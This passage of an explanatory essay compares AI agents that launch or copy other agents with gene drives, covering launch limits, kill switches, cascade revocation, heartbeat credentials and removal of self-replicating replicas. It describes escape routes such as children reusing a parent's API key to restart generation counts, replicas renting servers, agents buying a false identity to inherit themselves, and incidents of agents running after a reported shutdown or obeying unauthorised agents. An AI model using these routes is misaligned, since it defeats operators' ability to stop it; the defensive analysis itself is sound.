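| Claude Code | 3, adjustable | 20 per session | None |
| Codex | 1, adjustable | 6 open threads | None listed |
| OpenAI's multi-agent API | No limit | 3 in the whole family | None |
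| Hermes | 1, adjustable without a ceiling | 10 children | 2, for one-off runs only |
| OpenClaw | 5, which is also the maximum | 5 children per agent | None listed |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces its limit by withholding the launch tool from most subagents at the bottom level, so they have to do the work themselves. OpenAI says that in its multi-agent API, a service for developers building their own applications, a family of agents can grow to any depth as long as only a few are active at a time. For Codex, OpenAI advises users to keep the default of one level, because with more levels a broad instruction can set off repeated rounds of launches.

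OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes a depth limit that an operator can change even for existing sessions. Raising the limit gives launch rights back to agents that had none. This helps an operator who set it too low, but an agent with access to the setting could renew the whole family's rights.

The strictest rule is in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a design for agent security in which child agents cannot launch children. The model can only propose actions. A separate program, which the agents cannot modify, checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. The program would therefore also check an ordinary command that starts a child, but it would have to recognise what the command does in order to block it. In 280 attack tests that assumed the model was already compromised, the system blocked 98.9% of attacks under its default settings and all of them under its strictest.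 Fokou designed both the system and the tests, and assumes that an attacker cannot run code on the machine outside the agent system.

Barring subagents from launching their own subagents makes the system easier to follow, because every subagent reports directly to the main agent. But it also rules out some useful arrangements, such as a reviewer subagent that launches a separate agent to verify each problem it finds.

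### Why depth alone is a weak cap

A depth limit does not restrict how many children each agent may have. With fifty children per agent instead of five, the three-generation family of 156 becomes one of

$$1 + 50 + 50^2 + 50^3 = 127{,}551.$$

Even Parallax's rule, on its own, would let one agent launch 127,550 children directly. Similarly, a certificate authority with a path length of zero can still certify millions of websites.

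Limiting how many agents run at once helps control cost and load, but the total number launched can keep growing. A Claude Code session that allows 20 subagents at once can run 200 in an hour if each takes six minutes. A restarted subagent counts toward the limit but is not checked against it, so more than 20 can run at once.

Limits that apply separately to each agent are weaker still. In OpenClaw, a limit of five active children per agent and five levels allows a family of 3,906 agents. Another setting limits the number running at once to eight. One version of the documentation describes this limit as global, but another describes it as applying separately to each launching agent, in which case all 3,906 could run at once.

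### Dividing a fixed number of launches

A fixed total does cap the size of the family. The first agent receives an allotment of $N$ launches. Each launch uses up one, and the parent can give the child part of what remains, as Zhu and Wang's ledger does with money. If $L$ is the number of launches so far and $a_i$ is what agent $i$ has left, then

$$L + \sum_i a_i = N.$$

The family can never have more than $N + 1$ members, whatever its shape. With an allotment of $N = 155$ launches, the first agent could launch five children and give each of them 30 launches. Each child could then launch five of its own and give each of those five launches. Once these grandchildren have used their launches, none are left and the family has 156 members. If the first agent launched fifty children instead, it would have only 105 launches left to share among them.

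Takashita's simulations pointed to the same conclusion, since a limit on total launches stopped runaway growth that a high refusal rate did not. The closest example in a current product is from Nous Research, which limits a one-off run to launching two subagents in total.

An allotment is harder to enforce than a depth limit. A service can check depth from the chain of grants that leads to one agent alone, but to check an allotment it needs a shared record of what every other branch has used. Keeping that record would be cumbersome for something as widely distributed as internet certificates.

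Parents also have to guess which branches will need to launch more agents. If a child finishes with 20 unused launches, it can safely return them to its parent. But if finished agents also return the launches used to create them, the rule limits only how many agents exist at once. Developers must also decide whether restarting a finished subagent counts as a launch. If it doesn't, the same agents could keep working indefinitely.

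An allotment still allows a very long chain, since each agent could launch one child and pass on its remaining launches. With 155 launches, the last agent could be 155 generations away from the person who gave the original instruction. A depth limit prevents this, so it makes sense to use both.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A daisy chain runs down without outside enforcement because only half the offspring inherit C, and an animal cannot change that fraction. Software, however, is copied in full by default. If an agent's remaining launches are recorded in its own files, a copy of the agent has the same number, and either one could edit it. Something outside the agents therefore has to reduce the count at every launch and refuse launches that break the rule.

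A daisy chain usually spreads less if CRISPR cuts less reliably than expected, but a family of agents can grow without limit if the program that counts launches fails and lets requests through.

An agent can also regain access it was supposed to have lost by deliberately searching for new credentials, as the agents in Palisade's experiments did when they broke into servers. A daisy-chain drive can regain its lost elements through a rare accident that forms a "daisy necklace", and Noble and colleagues can make this rarer by changing the sequences.

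In some systems, agents in the last generation still have what they need to launch more. A Hermes child has no launch tool by default, but it might be able to use its parent's API key and its own terminal to start a second copy of Hermes, which would restart the generation count at zero. Nous Research blocks one similar route by denying children access to the scheduler. OpenClaw gives every subagent access to shared credentials as a fallback and does not yet support fully separate credentials for each agent.

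Verkuijl and colleagues compared two daisy-chain designs that differ in whether such leftovers could start spreading again. CRISPR needs both a guide RNA and Cas9, the cutting protein. In one design, A carries its own guide and needs only Cas9 from B. If another gene drive in the same population supplied Cas9, A could start spreading again long after B and C had gone. In the other design, A carries neither component, so outside Cas9 cannot restart it. However, this safer design performs worse because B can go on cutting chromosomes where A is absent, which creates resistance. At the 85% cutting rate, A peaked at 80% instead of 92%.

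A subagent without launch rights can still start another agent if it has a command line, a harness and a valid key. To prevent this, developers could give it a key that the model provider accepts only for its current session, and a sandbox in which it cannot start another harness. As with the gene drive, this has a drawback, because a coding agent without a command line can do much less.

A launch limit also does nothing about agents that already exist, such as those the coordinator in OpenAI's July incident recruited by message. The youngest members of a family can keep running after it has used its last launch, much as A remains in the population after C and B have disappeared.

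A generation countdown does not stop a replica that has its own weights. In Palisade's chain of four machines, no model provider or original harness could refuse the next launch. Each new replica needs another machine with suitable processors, but this requirement is the same in every generation, so it may slow the spread but does not limit the number of generations.

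## How can a whole family of agents be stopped?

Limiting launches doesn't stop agents that are already running. To stop those, an operator can end their processes, withdraw their credentials, cut off the model service they depend on, or remove their copies from machines. People call each of these methods a kill switch, but they don't all stop the same agents.

In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Frazier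 (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

### Four kinds of kill switch

What a switch shuts off depends on the kind of agent:

| Act | Subagent inside a harness | Persistent agent | Replica with its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Stops it | Stops it until a scheduler or saved session restarts it | Stops one copy, if somebody has found the machine |
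| Withdraw credentials | Shuts it out of services that check them | Same | Same, but it keeps running |
| Cut off the model service | Stops it if it uses a hosted model | Same | No effect |
| Remove copies from machines | Rarely needed | Deletes its schedule and saved state | Works only if defenders find every copy |

Cutting off access to the model can be the quickest way to stop a family of agents. A Hermes child uses its parent's API key, so cancelling that key stops them both, along with anything else that uses it. If the children have their own keys, the operator has to find and cancel each one.

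Ending a process is less reliable than it looks, even inside a harness. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small programs that involved no language model. None fully ensured that all activity would stop after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In some, a tool already running in the background could finish its action after the framework reported the run as cancelled. One framework rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

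Khan proposes routing every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each data change. It can't block an action that bypasses it.

### Cascade revocation, step by step

To revoke a whole family's permissions, an operator needs to know which agents belong to it. Sato's *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure that starts at each child's launch. The document is an individual's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and the draft expires on 30 December 2026 unless Sato renews it.

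When an agent asks to launch a child, a control program outside the agents checks that the parent already holds every tool and permission it would pass on, and that the child may start fewer further generations than its parent. The program then gives the child a temporary identity and signs a launch record, which lists the parent, the permission behind the launch and the child's tools. The child must not start until the program has stored this record. By default, siblings may communicate only through their parent, so that the record shows who instructed whom.

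If the parent later tries to do something outside its permission, the control program halts it and, in a single step, enters its permission and those of all its descendants in a revocation register. It then sends a stop command to each running descendant. Within one region, this must take no more than 30 seconds unless the operator declares a longer limit. The program also records whether each agent stopped cleanly or partway through its work. If it cannot determine which, it must treat the work as unfinished.

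How far the cascade goes depends on what triggered it:

| Trigger | Descendants that lose permission | Who may authorise a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an absolute prohibition | All | The human principal |
| Action outside the agent's permission | All | The human principal |
| Limit on irreversible actions reached | All | The human principal |
| No response to a control signal | Only those left without valid authority | The operator |
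| Planned replacement or maintenance | None | The operator |
| Operator's order | All or none, as the operator chooses | The operator |
| Deadlock, where agents block one another | Agents in the deadlock, if nobody resolves it in time | The human principal |

An operator in a hurry could revoke only the parent agent's permissions and leave its descendants' permissions working. It would be safer to revoke the descendants' permissions too, unless the operator deliberately excludes them.

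### Agents with more than one parent

A cascade down a family tree works well if every agent has one parent, but some agents serve several others. For example, a translation agent might have permission from both a billing agent and a support agent. If the operator withdraws the billing agent's grant, a simple cascade also stops the translation agent's work for the support agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule. Let $G$ be the network of grants, $\text{reach}(G)$ the agents that a chain of valid grants connects to a trusted starting point, and $e$ the withdrawn grant. The agents that lose authority are

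$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

An agent therefore loses authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn grant. The translator and any helpers it has launched keep their authority through the support agent's grant. Without that grant, the translator would lose its authority, and so would any helpers that depended on it.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of agent workflow and input, 13 of which included an agent with more than one parent. They then simulated withdrawing 1,960 grants. A simple cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 36% of cases. A cascade limited to one company's agents was exactly right in 49%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where another company's agents also had to be revoked. The researchers designed the workflows, so these percentages don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

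A system that withdraws several grants at once must consider the withdrawals together. If a translator agent has grants from both a billing agent and a support agent, either grant is enough to keep it running. A system that considered each withdrawal separately would find that the other grant remained, and would leave the translator running after it had lost both. In random networks, considering withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches.

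The exact rule suits routine changes better than emergencies. If the billing agent has passed a hostile instruction to the translator, the translator can keep following it under its other grant. In an emergency, it is usually better to stop too many agents than too few, because the operator can restart the translator later.

The calculation took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the signed proof took just under half a second. These times don't include delivering the order to the services that must enforce it, which Liu and colleagues leave to other systems.

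### What a stop order can miss

A child that is offline when the order goes out does not receive it and can keep working on its own machine. But when it reconnects, services that check the register will refuse it.

Withdrawing an agent's credential may not end its access immediately. To save time, a service may check the credential once and cache the result, so the withdrawal has no effect there until the next check. The agent may also have used the credential to obtain others, which can stay valid after the first is withdrawn.

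Work already under way can continue even when everything seems to have stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator receives confirmation that the task has been cancelled, revokes its token and sees its process end. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

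Zhu and Wang propose that the operator withdraw the original grant centrally and that each provider block any later action that depends on it. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs with cancellation alone and in one with central withdrawal alone. It failed in both runs that combined central withdrawal with a block at the provider. The system reports success only with complete evidence. Otherwise, it reports that work is still active or that it cannot tell, and it never treats a timeout as success. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's staff in July 2026, when they found another version of the research model running days after reporting a complete shutdown.

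For irreversible actions, Sato's draft requires the control program to consult the register and commit the action in a single step.

An orphan agent may have nobody to order it to stop. For example, a scheduled agent could keep filing reports for an employee who left a year ago, using credentials that everyone has forgotten. A cascade could reach it, but only if somebody started one. Authority that lapses unless someone renews it would end without anyone giving an order.

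### Central checks, short-lived credentials and heartbeats

With a central check, a service looks up the agent's permission in a register before allowing each action. Withdrawing permission takes effect as soon as the change reaches the register. But if the service loses its connection to the register, it must either refuse legitimate agents or risk accepting revoked ones.

A short-lived credential removes the need to ask each time. It might last five minutes, after which the agent needs a new one. The operator stops the agent by refusing to renew the credential, but the agent can continue until the current one expires.

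Heartbeats shorten that delay by making children depend on regular signals from their parent. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a system in which the parent signs a short, time-stamped message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. A child attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and adds its own signature. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can check requests even when it can't reach a central authority.

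When an operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the children lose access without receiving any order. If $W$ is the maximum age of a heartbeat, $\Delta$ the interval between heartbeats and $\epsilon$ the largest clock error, the children can keep acting for at most

$$W + \Delta + \epsilon.$$

With accurate clocks, that is 40 seconds in this example, and Deochake measured 39.2. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all 48 descendants lost access within 16 seconds of the first agent's shutdown, under the limit of 20. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its limit of 8. For the cascade to work, services have to check heartbeats from every level above an agent. Otherwise, a child that had lost its own access could keep signing heartbeats for its children.

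Heartbeats don't depend on the agent's cooperation. In another test, Deochake gave a worker a hostile instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. The worker kept making calls after its parent's shutdown, but all ten failed.

The main weakness is that a compromised parent keeps its children running until somebody notices and shuts it down. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can also produce valid heartbeats until every service receives an order to reject that key. Deochake recommends storing the key in secure hardware. Clock errors can also add to the delay, which rose to a measured 70 seconds when a service's clock was 30 seconds slow.

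Heartbeats work well for short-lived subagents, because a child loses its access soon after its parent disappears. An agent meant to outlive its parent would need heartbeats from another source, such as the operator's scheduler. Zhu and Wang point out that the authority ledger described earlier could also use heartbeats to cut off a line of agents.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that the 156 agents in the earlier example each act once every ten seconds and have five-minute credentials. If they all renewed their credentials just before the operator stopped renewals, they can take

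$$156 \times \frac{300}{10} = 4{,}680$$

more actions. If they renewed at different times, and each only when its old credential expired, the total would be about half that.

Liu and colleagues give a general formula for this cost, $v(T+\delta)$, where $v$ is the number of actions per second, $T$ the credential's lifetime and $\delta$ the time it takes to deliver the order. The family takes 15.6 actions per second, so a 30-second delivery delay would add 468. With immediate delivery, the methods compare as follows:

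| Method | Longest delay | Further actions by 156 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 3,600 seconds | 56,160 |
| Five-minute credentials | 300 seconds | 4,680 |
| Heartbeats every 10 seconds, accepted for 30 | 40 seconds | 624 |
| Central check before every action | None once the register has the order | 0 |

Deochake's headline claim of a 90-fold improvement compares heartbeats with one-hour tokens. Compared with five-minute credentials, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

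Deochake also tested five workers running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the parent was shut down, workers with heartbeats made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then lost access. Workers with one-hour tokens made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens would have stayed valid for almost another hour. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, estimates that a faster system, making 100 calls per second, could make about 6,000 unauthorised calls in a minute.

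Shorter credential lifetimes reduce this problem but make outages more damaging. Agents that renew five-minute credentials halfway through can all keep working through a two-minute outage, but with Deochake's settings, a legitimate family freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats. Occasional losses matter much less, because a child loses access only after missing four heartbeats in a row. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Operators could accept older heartbeats to survive longer outages, but every extra ten seconds would allow the family of 156 agents another 156 actions after a shutdown.

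The choice between short-lived credentials and a central check should depend on what the agents can do. Credentials that expire after five minutes may be good enough for reading public web pages. For payments or deleting data, a central check just before the action seems worth the risk of an interruption.

### Replicas that need no permission

All these methods depend on a service that can refuse the agent, but a replica with its own copy of the weights can run without such a service. A legal duty on developers has a similar limit, because a developer can shut down a model on its own servers but cannot switch off weights that other people have downloaded.

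Defenders then have to remove the copies, and shutting down one infected computer is not enough if others are already running, as Min, in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, notes. Suppose there are 20 replicas and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

A single missed replica could restart the spread. Ordinary malware has recovered from large police operations in this way. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, gives the example of Emotet, which agencies from eight countries tried to shut down in 2021 by seizing servers and making arrests. It was spreading again within a year. Defenders could also release a program to hunt for replicas, though that program might be hard to control too.

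### Agents that copy only their prompts and memory

The essay's main concern is agents that can spread without copying any weights. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in its personality and instructions, which are stored in text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The harness is free to download, and a provider can run the model. An agent with its owner's login for a hosting company could rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files there and start a second instance. Even with its history and to-do list, the upload would take only about a second.

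The essay considers four ways to shut down such agents, none of them certain to work. A hosting company can switch off the server, but it first has to notice the agent, which looks like an ordinary web application that calls a language model. A model provider can block those calls, but the agent may switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. Financial companies can freeze the agent's cards, but cryptocurrency may be harder to cut off. Defenders can also exploit security flaws in the agent's harness until its developers fix them.

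The model provider may still be the best place to intervene, because few companies offer the strongest models. In early 2026, only the most advanced models could sustain such agents for long. Intervening through providers is becoming less effective as open-weight models improve. In Palisade's experiment, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters could already drive the chain across four machines.

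The essay says these agents will probably cause less harm than replicas with their own weights, and compares them to computer viruses. They might run scams, send spam or use up computing power. But they could appear sooner, because copying a few text files takes much less skill than moving and running a large model.

### Agents that outlive their owners

Agents on a blockchain may have no single hosting company that can shut them down. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that hold their own digital wallets, earn money by trading or selling services, and spend it on computing and access to a model. Some keep their keys in sealed hardware that even the person who deployed the agent cannot open. An agent that runs out of money freezes, but anyone can revive it by sending more, even decades later. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, already runs agents that have wallets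 and create successors.

If the owner dies or loses the key, the agent is orphaned, but the blockchain doesn't record the change. Hu and Fangting write that such agents have no kill switch, which is nearly true. In 2016, stopping a single rogue program called The DAO required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. Less drastically, issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency) can freeze the agent's funds, and websites can stop listing its services, but these steps may only isolate the agent and don't shut it down.

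As a possible remedy, Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. In the last of their scenarios for defeating it, an agent buys a false human identity, names it as heir and so inherits itself. A "heartbeat" from the owner might be harder to fake, because the agent's wallet would lock unless the owner regularly renewed access with a key that the agent did not hold. Developers would have to include this lock from the start, since even the author of a blockchain program usually cannot recall it after launch.

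## Can a second release undo the first, as a reversal drive is meant to?

Defenders who remove replicas one machine at a time may miss some, so they might instead release a program that spreads as the replicas did and removes them as it goes. Biologists have tested a similar approach against gene drives. In caged insects, a second release has stopped a drive and even replaced it, but it usually leaves some of its own genetic material behind, and sometimes the first drive survives too.

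### How one drive can counter another

Because a homing drive can be aimed at almost any DNA sequence, a second drive can cut the first one and take its place. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues proposed several such drives in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014). A reversal drive overwrites an earlier drive and can restore the gene that the earlier drive changed. An immunising drive rewrites the sequence that an unwanted drive would cut, so the unwanted drive cannot copy itself there. An immunising reversal drive does both. Later designs disable the first drive without replacing it.

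| Countermeasure | Where it copies itself | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal drive | In animals with the first drive | Its guide RNAs, and Cas9 if it carries its own |
| Immunising drive | In ordinary animals | Cas9, guide RNAs and a rewritten target |
| Immunising reversal drive | In both | Cas9, guide RNAs and a rewritten target |
| Disabling element | In animals with the first drive | Itself and the disabled drive |
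| Anti-CRISPR gene | Nowhere, as it passes on like an ordinary gene | Itself and often the first drive |

In 2015, a Harvard team that included Esvelt tested an overwriting drive in baker's yeast. The first drive broke a gene, which turned the yeast red. The second cut the first and supplied a working copy of the gene. When the researchers mated yeast carrying one drive with yeast carrying the other, all the resulting colonies were the normal pale colour, and the second drive had overwritten more than 99% of the copies of the first. These were single matings, so they did not show how the two drives would compete in a population.

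### Competing elements in fruit flies

*Active Genetic Neutralizing Elements for Halting or Deleting Gene Drives* (Xu, Bulger and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of genetic element against a gene drive in fruit flies. Neither carries Cas9, so each can copy itself only in a fly that gets Cas9 from the drive. An e-CHACR has one guide RNA for copying itself and another that directs Cas9 to cut the Cas9 gene. An ERACR sits at the same place in the genome as the drive and directs Cas9 to cut on both sides of the drive, so the cell replaces the drive with the ERACR.

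Three cages began with equal numbers of e-CHACR and drive flies. The e-CHACR took over in about nine generations, and every copy of the drive that the researchers then tested had stopped working. ERACRs started in only a quarter of the flies. The best version eliminated the drive in five or six generations, and a simpler one almost did so in nine. The best version succeeded partly because it also restored the flies' normal body colour, and normally coloured females prefer males of the same colour.

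The ERACRs were less reliable in crosses between individual flies, where the researchers could follow each chromosome. They replaced the drive as intended only about 31% of the time. About 24% of the time, they left it in place with small mutations at both cut sites that would protect it from another attempt. In females, about 43% of the target chromosomes lost the drive without gaining the ERACR, and most of these were so damaged that males inheriting them could not survive. Much of this was hard to see in the cages because damaged chromosomes soon disappeared from the population.

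About 1% of outcomes were stranger, including a few flies in which parts of the drive and the ERACR fused into a new element that could still copy itself to some extent. One e-CHACR failed to spread at all, probably because it destroyed the drive's Cas9 before using it to copy itself.

### Blocking a drive without cutting it

A gene for a protein that blocks Cas9 avoids these accidents because it doesn't cut DNA. Taxiarchi, Beaghton and colleagues (2021), in *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread*, put such a gene into malaria mosquitoes. Without the gene, mosquitoes with one copy of a drive passed the drive to between 88.5% and 100% of their offspring, depending on the drive. With the gene, they passed the drive to about half, as with an ordinary gene.

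The researchers then set up cages of 600 mosquitoes, half of them carrying a drive that makes females sterile if they inherit two copies. In two cages, 20% of the mosquitoes were males with the blocking gene. The populations in the two cages without these males died out after six and eleven generations. The two with them were still producing eggs after sixteen generations, though only 27% and 43% as many as in the first. The single release had kept these populations alive but had not removed the drive, which about 87% of the mosquitoes still carried.

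Repeated releases did better in *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (D’Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues, 2024), which used a healthier strain and added males with the blocking gene throughout the experiment. The drive disappeared from a medium-sized cage after 180 days. In a large cage it peaked at 56% of mosquitoes and then fluctuated between 5% and 20% for the last 60 days. The experiment had only one treated cage of each size, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

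A blocking protein can work against any drive that uses the same kind of Cas9, so defenders would not need a new protein for each drive. But it would also block a later drive that people wanted, for as long as the gene for the protein persisted.

### Why the first drive may survive

Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*, used a mathematical model to find a more basic problem. A reversal drive without its own Cas9 can coexist with its target in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. The first drive spreads through ordinary animals by copying itself, and the reversal drive spreads in the same way through animals that carry the first drive. Once the first drive is rare, the reversal drive has little left to convert, and ordinary animals do better because they don't carry the reversal drive, which reduces fitness. Their recovery gives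 the first drive new animals to convert.

The model gives a simple result if copying never fails and animals with two copies of the first drive leave no offspring. Let $s$ be the fitness cost to animals with two copies of the reversal drive, or with one copy of each drive. Solving Vella and colleagues' equations for the point at which the three types balance gives the first drive a frequency of

$$H^{*} = \frac{s}{4-3s}.$$

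With the 20% loss of fitness in one of their examples, the first drive settles at about 6%, and the rest is split equally between the reversal drive and the ordinary gene. With a 5% loss, the first drive settles at about 1.3%. It would fall to zero only if the reversal drive did not reduce its carriers' fitness at all.

A bigger release can be less effective. In the same example, releasing one reversal-drive animal for every animal already in the population brought the population close to this balance, where the first drive persisted. Releasing a tenth as many let the first drive spread further initially but later pushed it close to zero, where it could easily die out by chance. A very large release would probably eliminate the first drive, if defenders could breed enough animals.

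An immunising reversal drive breaks the cycle because it converts ordinary animals too. In the model it always removed the first drive, whatever the size of the release. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives*, a 2022 review, reports that models that include chance also favour this design. But the immunising drive replaces the ordinary gene throughout the population and leaves a working Cas9 in place, unless and until resistant animals displace those that carry it. Vella and colleagues conclude that no countermeasure is a complete solution.

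### Should anyone rely on a reversal drive?

Even a perfect genetic reversal would not restore the environment, as Esvelt and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed reversal drives. If a drive wiped out an insect species and the birds that fed on it starved, overwriting the drive would not bring back either.

In 2016, a panel of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised researchers and regulators not to rely solely on a reversal drive to mitigate another drive's effects. Xu and colleagues agree, although their own elements worked well in cages. They argue that having a remedy ready doesn't justify releasing a drive, because anyone worried about the first release has even more reason to worry about a second. The yeast researchers had recommended that scientists consider building a corrective drive alongside any drive intended for release. The two positions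 are compatible, since a corrective drive can be worth having even if it doesn't justify the risk of a release.

The remedies are also untested outside laboratories, because nobody has yet released a CRISPR homing drive in the wild, according to *Finding the perfect promoter for Cas9 in homing gene drives*. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* treats genetic reversal as a theoretical possibility and suggests insecticide, which does not reproduce, as another option for the first trials.

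### Do gene drives favour the defender?

Esvelt has nevertheless argued that gene drives favour defenders over attackers, because a drive is slow, easy to detect and possible to overwrite. The 2014 paper contains much of the reasoning. A drive generally needs several dozen generations to reach a whole population, and a reversal drive can spread just as fast. Genome sequencing can reveal a drive, and because Cas9 occurs naturally only in bacteria and similar microbes, finding its gene in an insect is a clear sign of engineering.

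This is a good argument about mosquitoes if someone is monitoring for gene drives, but regular tests of livestock, crops and wild species would be expensive. Defenders also need time to build a countermeasure, and Esvelt and colleagues expected building the first drive in a new species to take months or years.

Each part of the argument is weaker for AI replicas. At the pace of Palisade's chain of four machines, replicas would go through more than 25 generations before a defender who takes a day to respond could act. Detection is harder because a replica may use the same open weights as thousands of lawful agents. A replica may also be hard to overwrite, because it could fix the flaw it entered through and prevent anything else from getting in the same way.

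### Welchia and Emotet

In August 2003, a worm named Blaster began spreading between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. About a week later, an unknown programmer released the software equivalent of a reversal drive, a second worm called Welchia or Nachi that used the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and then searched for more computers to enter.

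Welchia did much of its damage by searching for other machines. Each copy sent out large numbers of test messages, and the traffic clogged networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy and Marine Corps. Welchia also entered computers that had never had Blaster. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but that was months away and did not limit the traffic before then.

The police removed Emotet in 2021 without using a worm. Computers infected with Emotet regularly contacted its servers for updates. After seizing servers in January, the police used this channel to send a file made by Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators and removed Emotet on 25 April. It could not spread by itself, so it reached only computers that checked for an update. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, or prevent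 Emotet from returning later.

Emotet's own design made central removal possible. Blaster had no central server to send a removal order, so a removal program had to find each computer itself or wait for the owner to act. The fruit fly elements are closer to the Emotet file because they work only where the drive supplies Cas9. An immunising reversal drive is more like Welchia because it carries its own means of copying and also changes animals that never had the first drive.

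The two removals also differed in legal authority. Welchia's author had none, and good intentions do not generally excuse breaking into other people's computers. Police distributed the Emotet file in a criminal investigation, but it changed computers in many countries without asking their owners. The US Justice Department stressed that foreign police, not FBI agents, had placed the file on servers abroad. In an operation announced in January 2025, the FBI had warrants from a US court to make the PlugX malware delete itself from about 4,258 American computers. A warrant names the target and expires, which gives a court some control over the removal.

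### Three ways to remove replicas

Defenders against AI replicas have similar options:

| Method | What it can reach | Main weakness | Who can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading counter-agent | Machines that nobody has identified | It may spread out of control | Perhaps nobody |
| Patches installed in advance | Machines whose owners or suppliers update them | Replicas already inside keep running | The supplier or the owner |
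| Removal by an authorised operator | Known machines, or any channel the replicas use | It misses unknown copies | The operator or a court |

Operators would be most tempted to release a counter-agent against replicas that run their own weights and contact no central server, because they have no channel for removing them. But the counter-agent would have to search for replicas as Welchia did. If replicas were on 1,000 of a million reachable machines, a counter-agent that entered every machine to check it would break into 999 clean ones for each replica it found. It would also have to multiply quickly to catch up with a growing population, so if it had a fault, defenders would have to contain it as well as the replicas.

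A counter-agent built on a language model has a weakness that Welchia lacked, because it reads text on the machines it enters and a replica could leave instructions there for it. Agents in OpenAI's July incident took orders from other agents that had no authority over them, and the Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment used malware against one another. Neither case tested a counter-agent, but both give reason to doubt that one would keep to its task.

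Patches are closer to immunising animals in advance, but they don't have to spread by inheritance. *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* points out that releasing animals resistant to a drive does little if the drive hardly harms its carriers, because resistance then gives too little advantage to spread well.

Not every machine needs the patch to stop the spread. If each replica would otherwise leave $R$ further copies and picks its targets at random, patching a share $v$ of them reduces this to $R(1-v)$. The line then tends to die out if

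$$v > 1-\frac{1}{R}.$$

With four attempts per replica at a 33% success rate, $R$ is 1.32, and patching about a quarter of the machines is enough. With forty attempts, more than 92% of the machines need patches. Patching protects less if a replica can switch to a different flaw, so the patches have to cover the other flaws too.

An authorised operator, such as a hosting company or a police force with a warrant, can remove replicas from machines it can already reach. The operator will not find every copy, but a mistake affects only those machines. If the replicas depend on a shared server for updates or for their model, the operator may be able to reach them all through it, as the police did with Emotet. It seems best to patch machines before removing the replicas, because a cleaned machine that still has the flaw can be taken over again.

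### Who answers for the remover?

Whoever launches a remover should answer for the damage it does, by the same reasoning applied earlier to the scraper. A hosting company can tell its customers who deleted their files and what was deleted. But when a counter-agent damages a computer, the owner may not know who launched it, or even whether the damage came from the counter-agent or from the replica it was sent to remove.

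Whoever authorises a remover also needs a way to withdraw that authority. An operator can stop sending out a removal file, but copies of a counter-agent are already on other people's machines, where they can keep running without permission. The developer could make each copy check for a fresh signed order before it enters another machine, but an attacker who captured a copy could remove the check. The developer could instead give the counter-agent a fixed number of launches, but if each copy cleans one machine, 1,000 launches cannot clear 10,000 replicas.

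Stopping a remover does not restore what it has deleted. If the remover deleted a hospital's scheduling agent after mistaking it for a replica, the hospital would need the agent's files back. An operator can guard against this by suspending a suspected replica and keeping a copy of its files until the machine's owner has had a chance to object.

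## Can agents that launch agents be tested in stages, like gene drives?

Biologists want to find a gene drive's faults before they release it, because attempts to stop or reverse a release may fail. They plan to test it in stages, starting indoors and gradually moving outdoors, deciding before each one whether to proceed. Developers could test families of agents in a similar way, but they would face some of the same difficulties.

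### The pathway for mosquitoes

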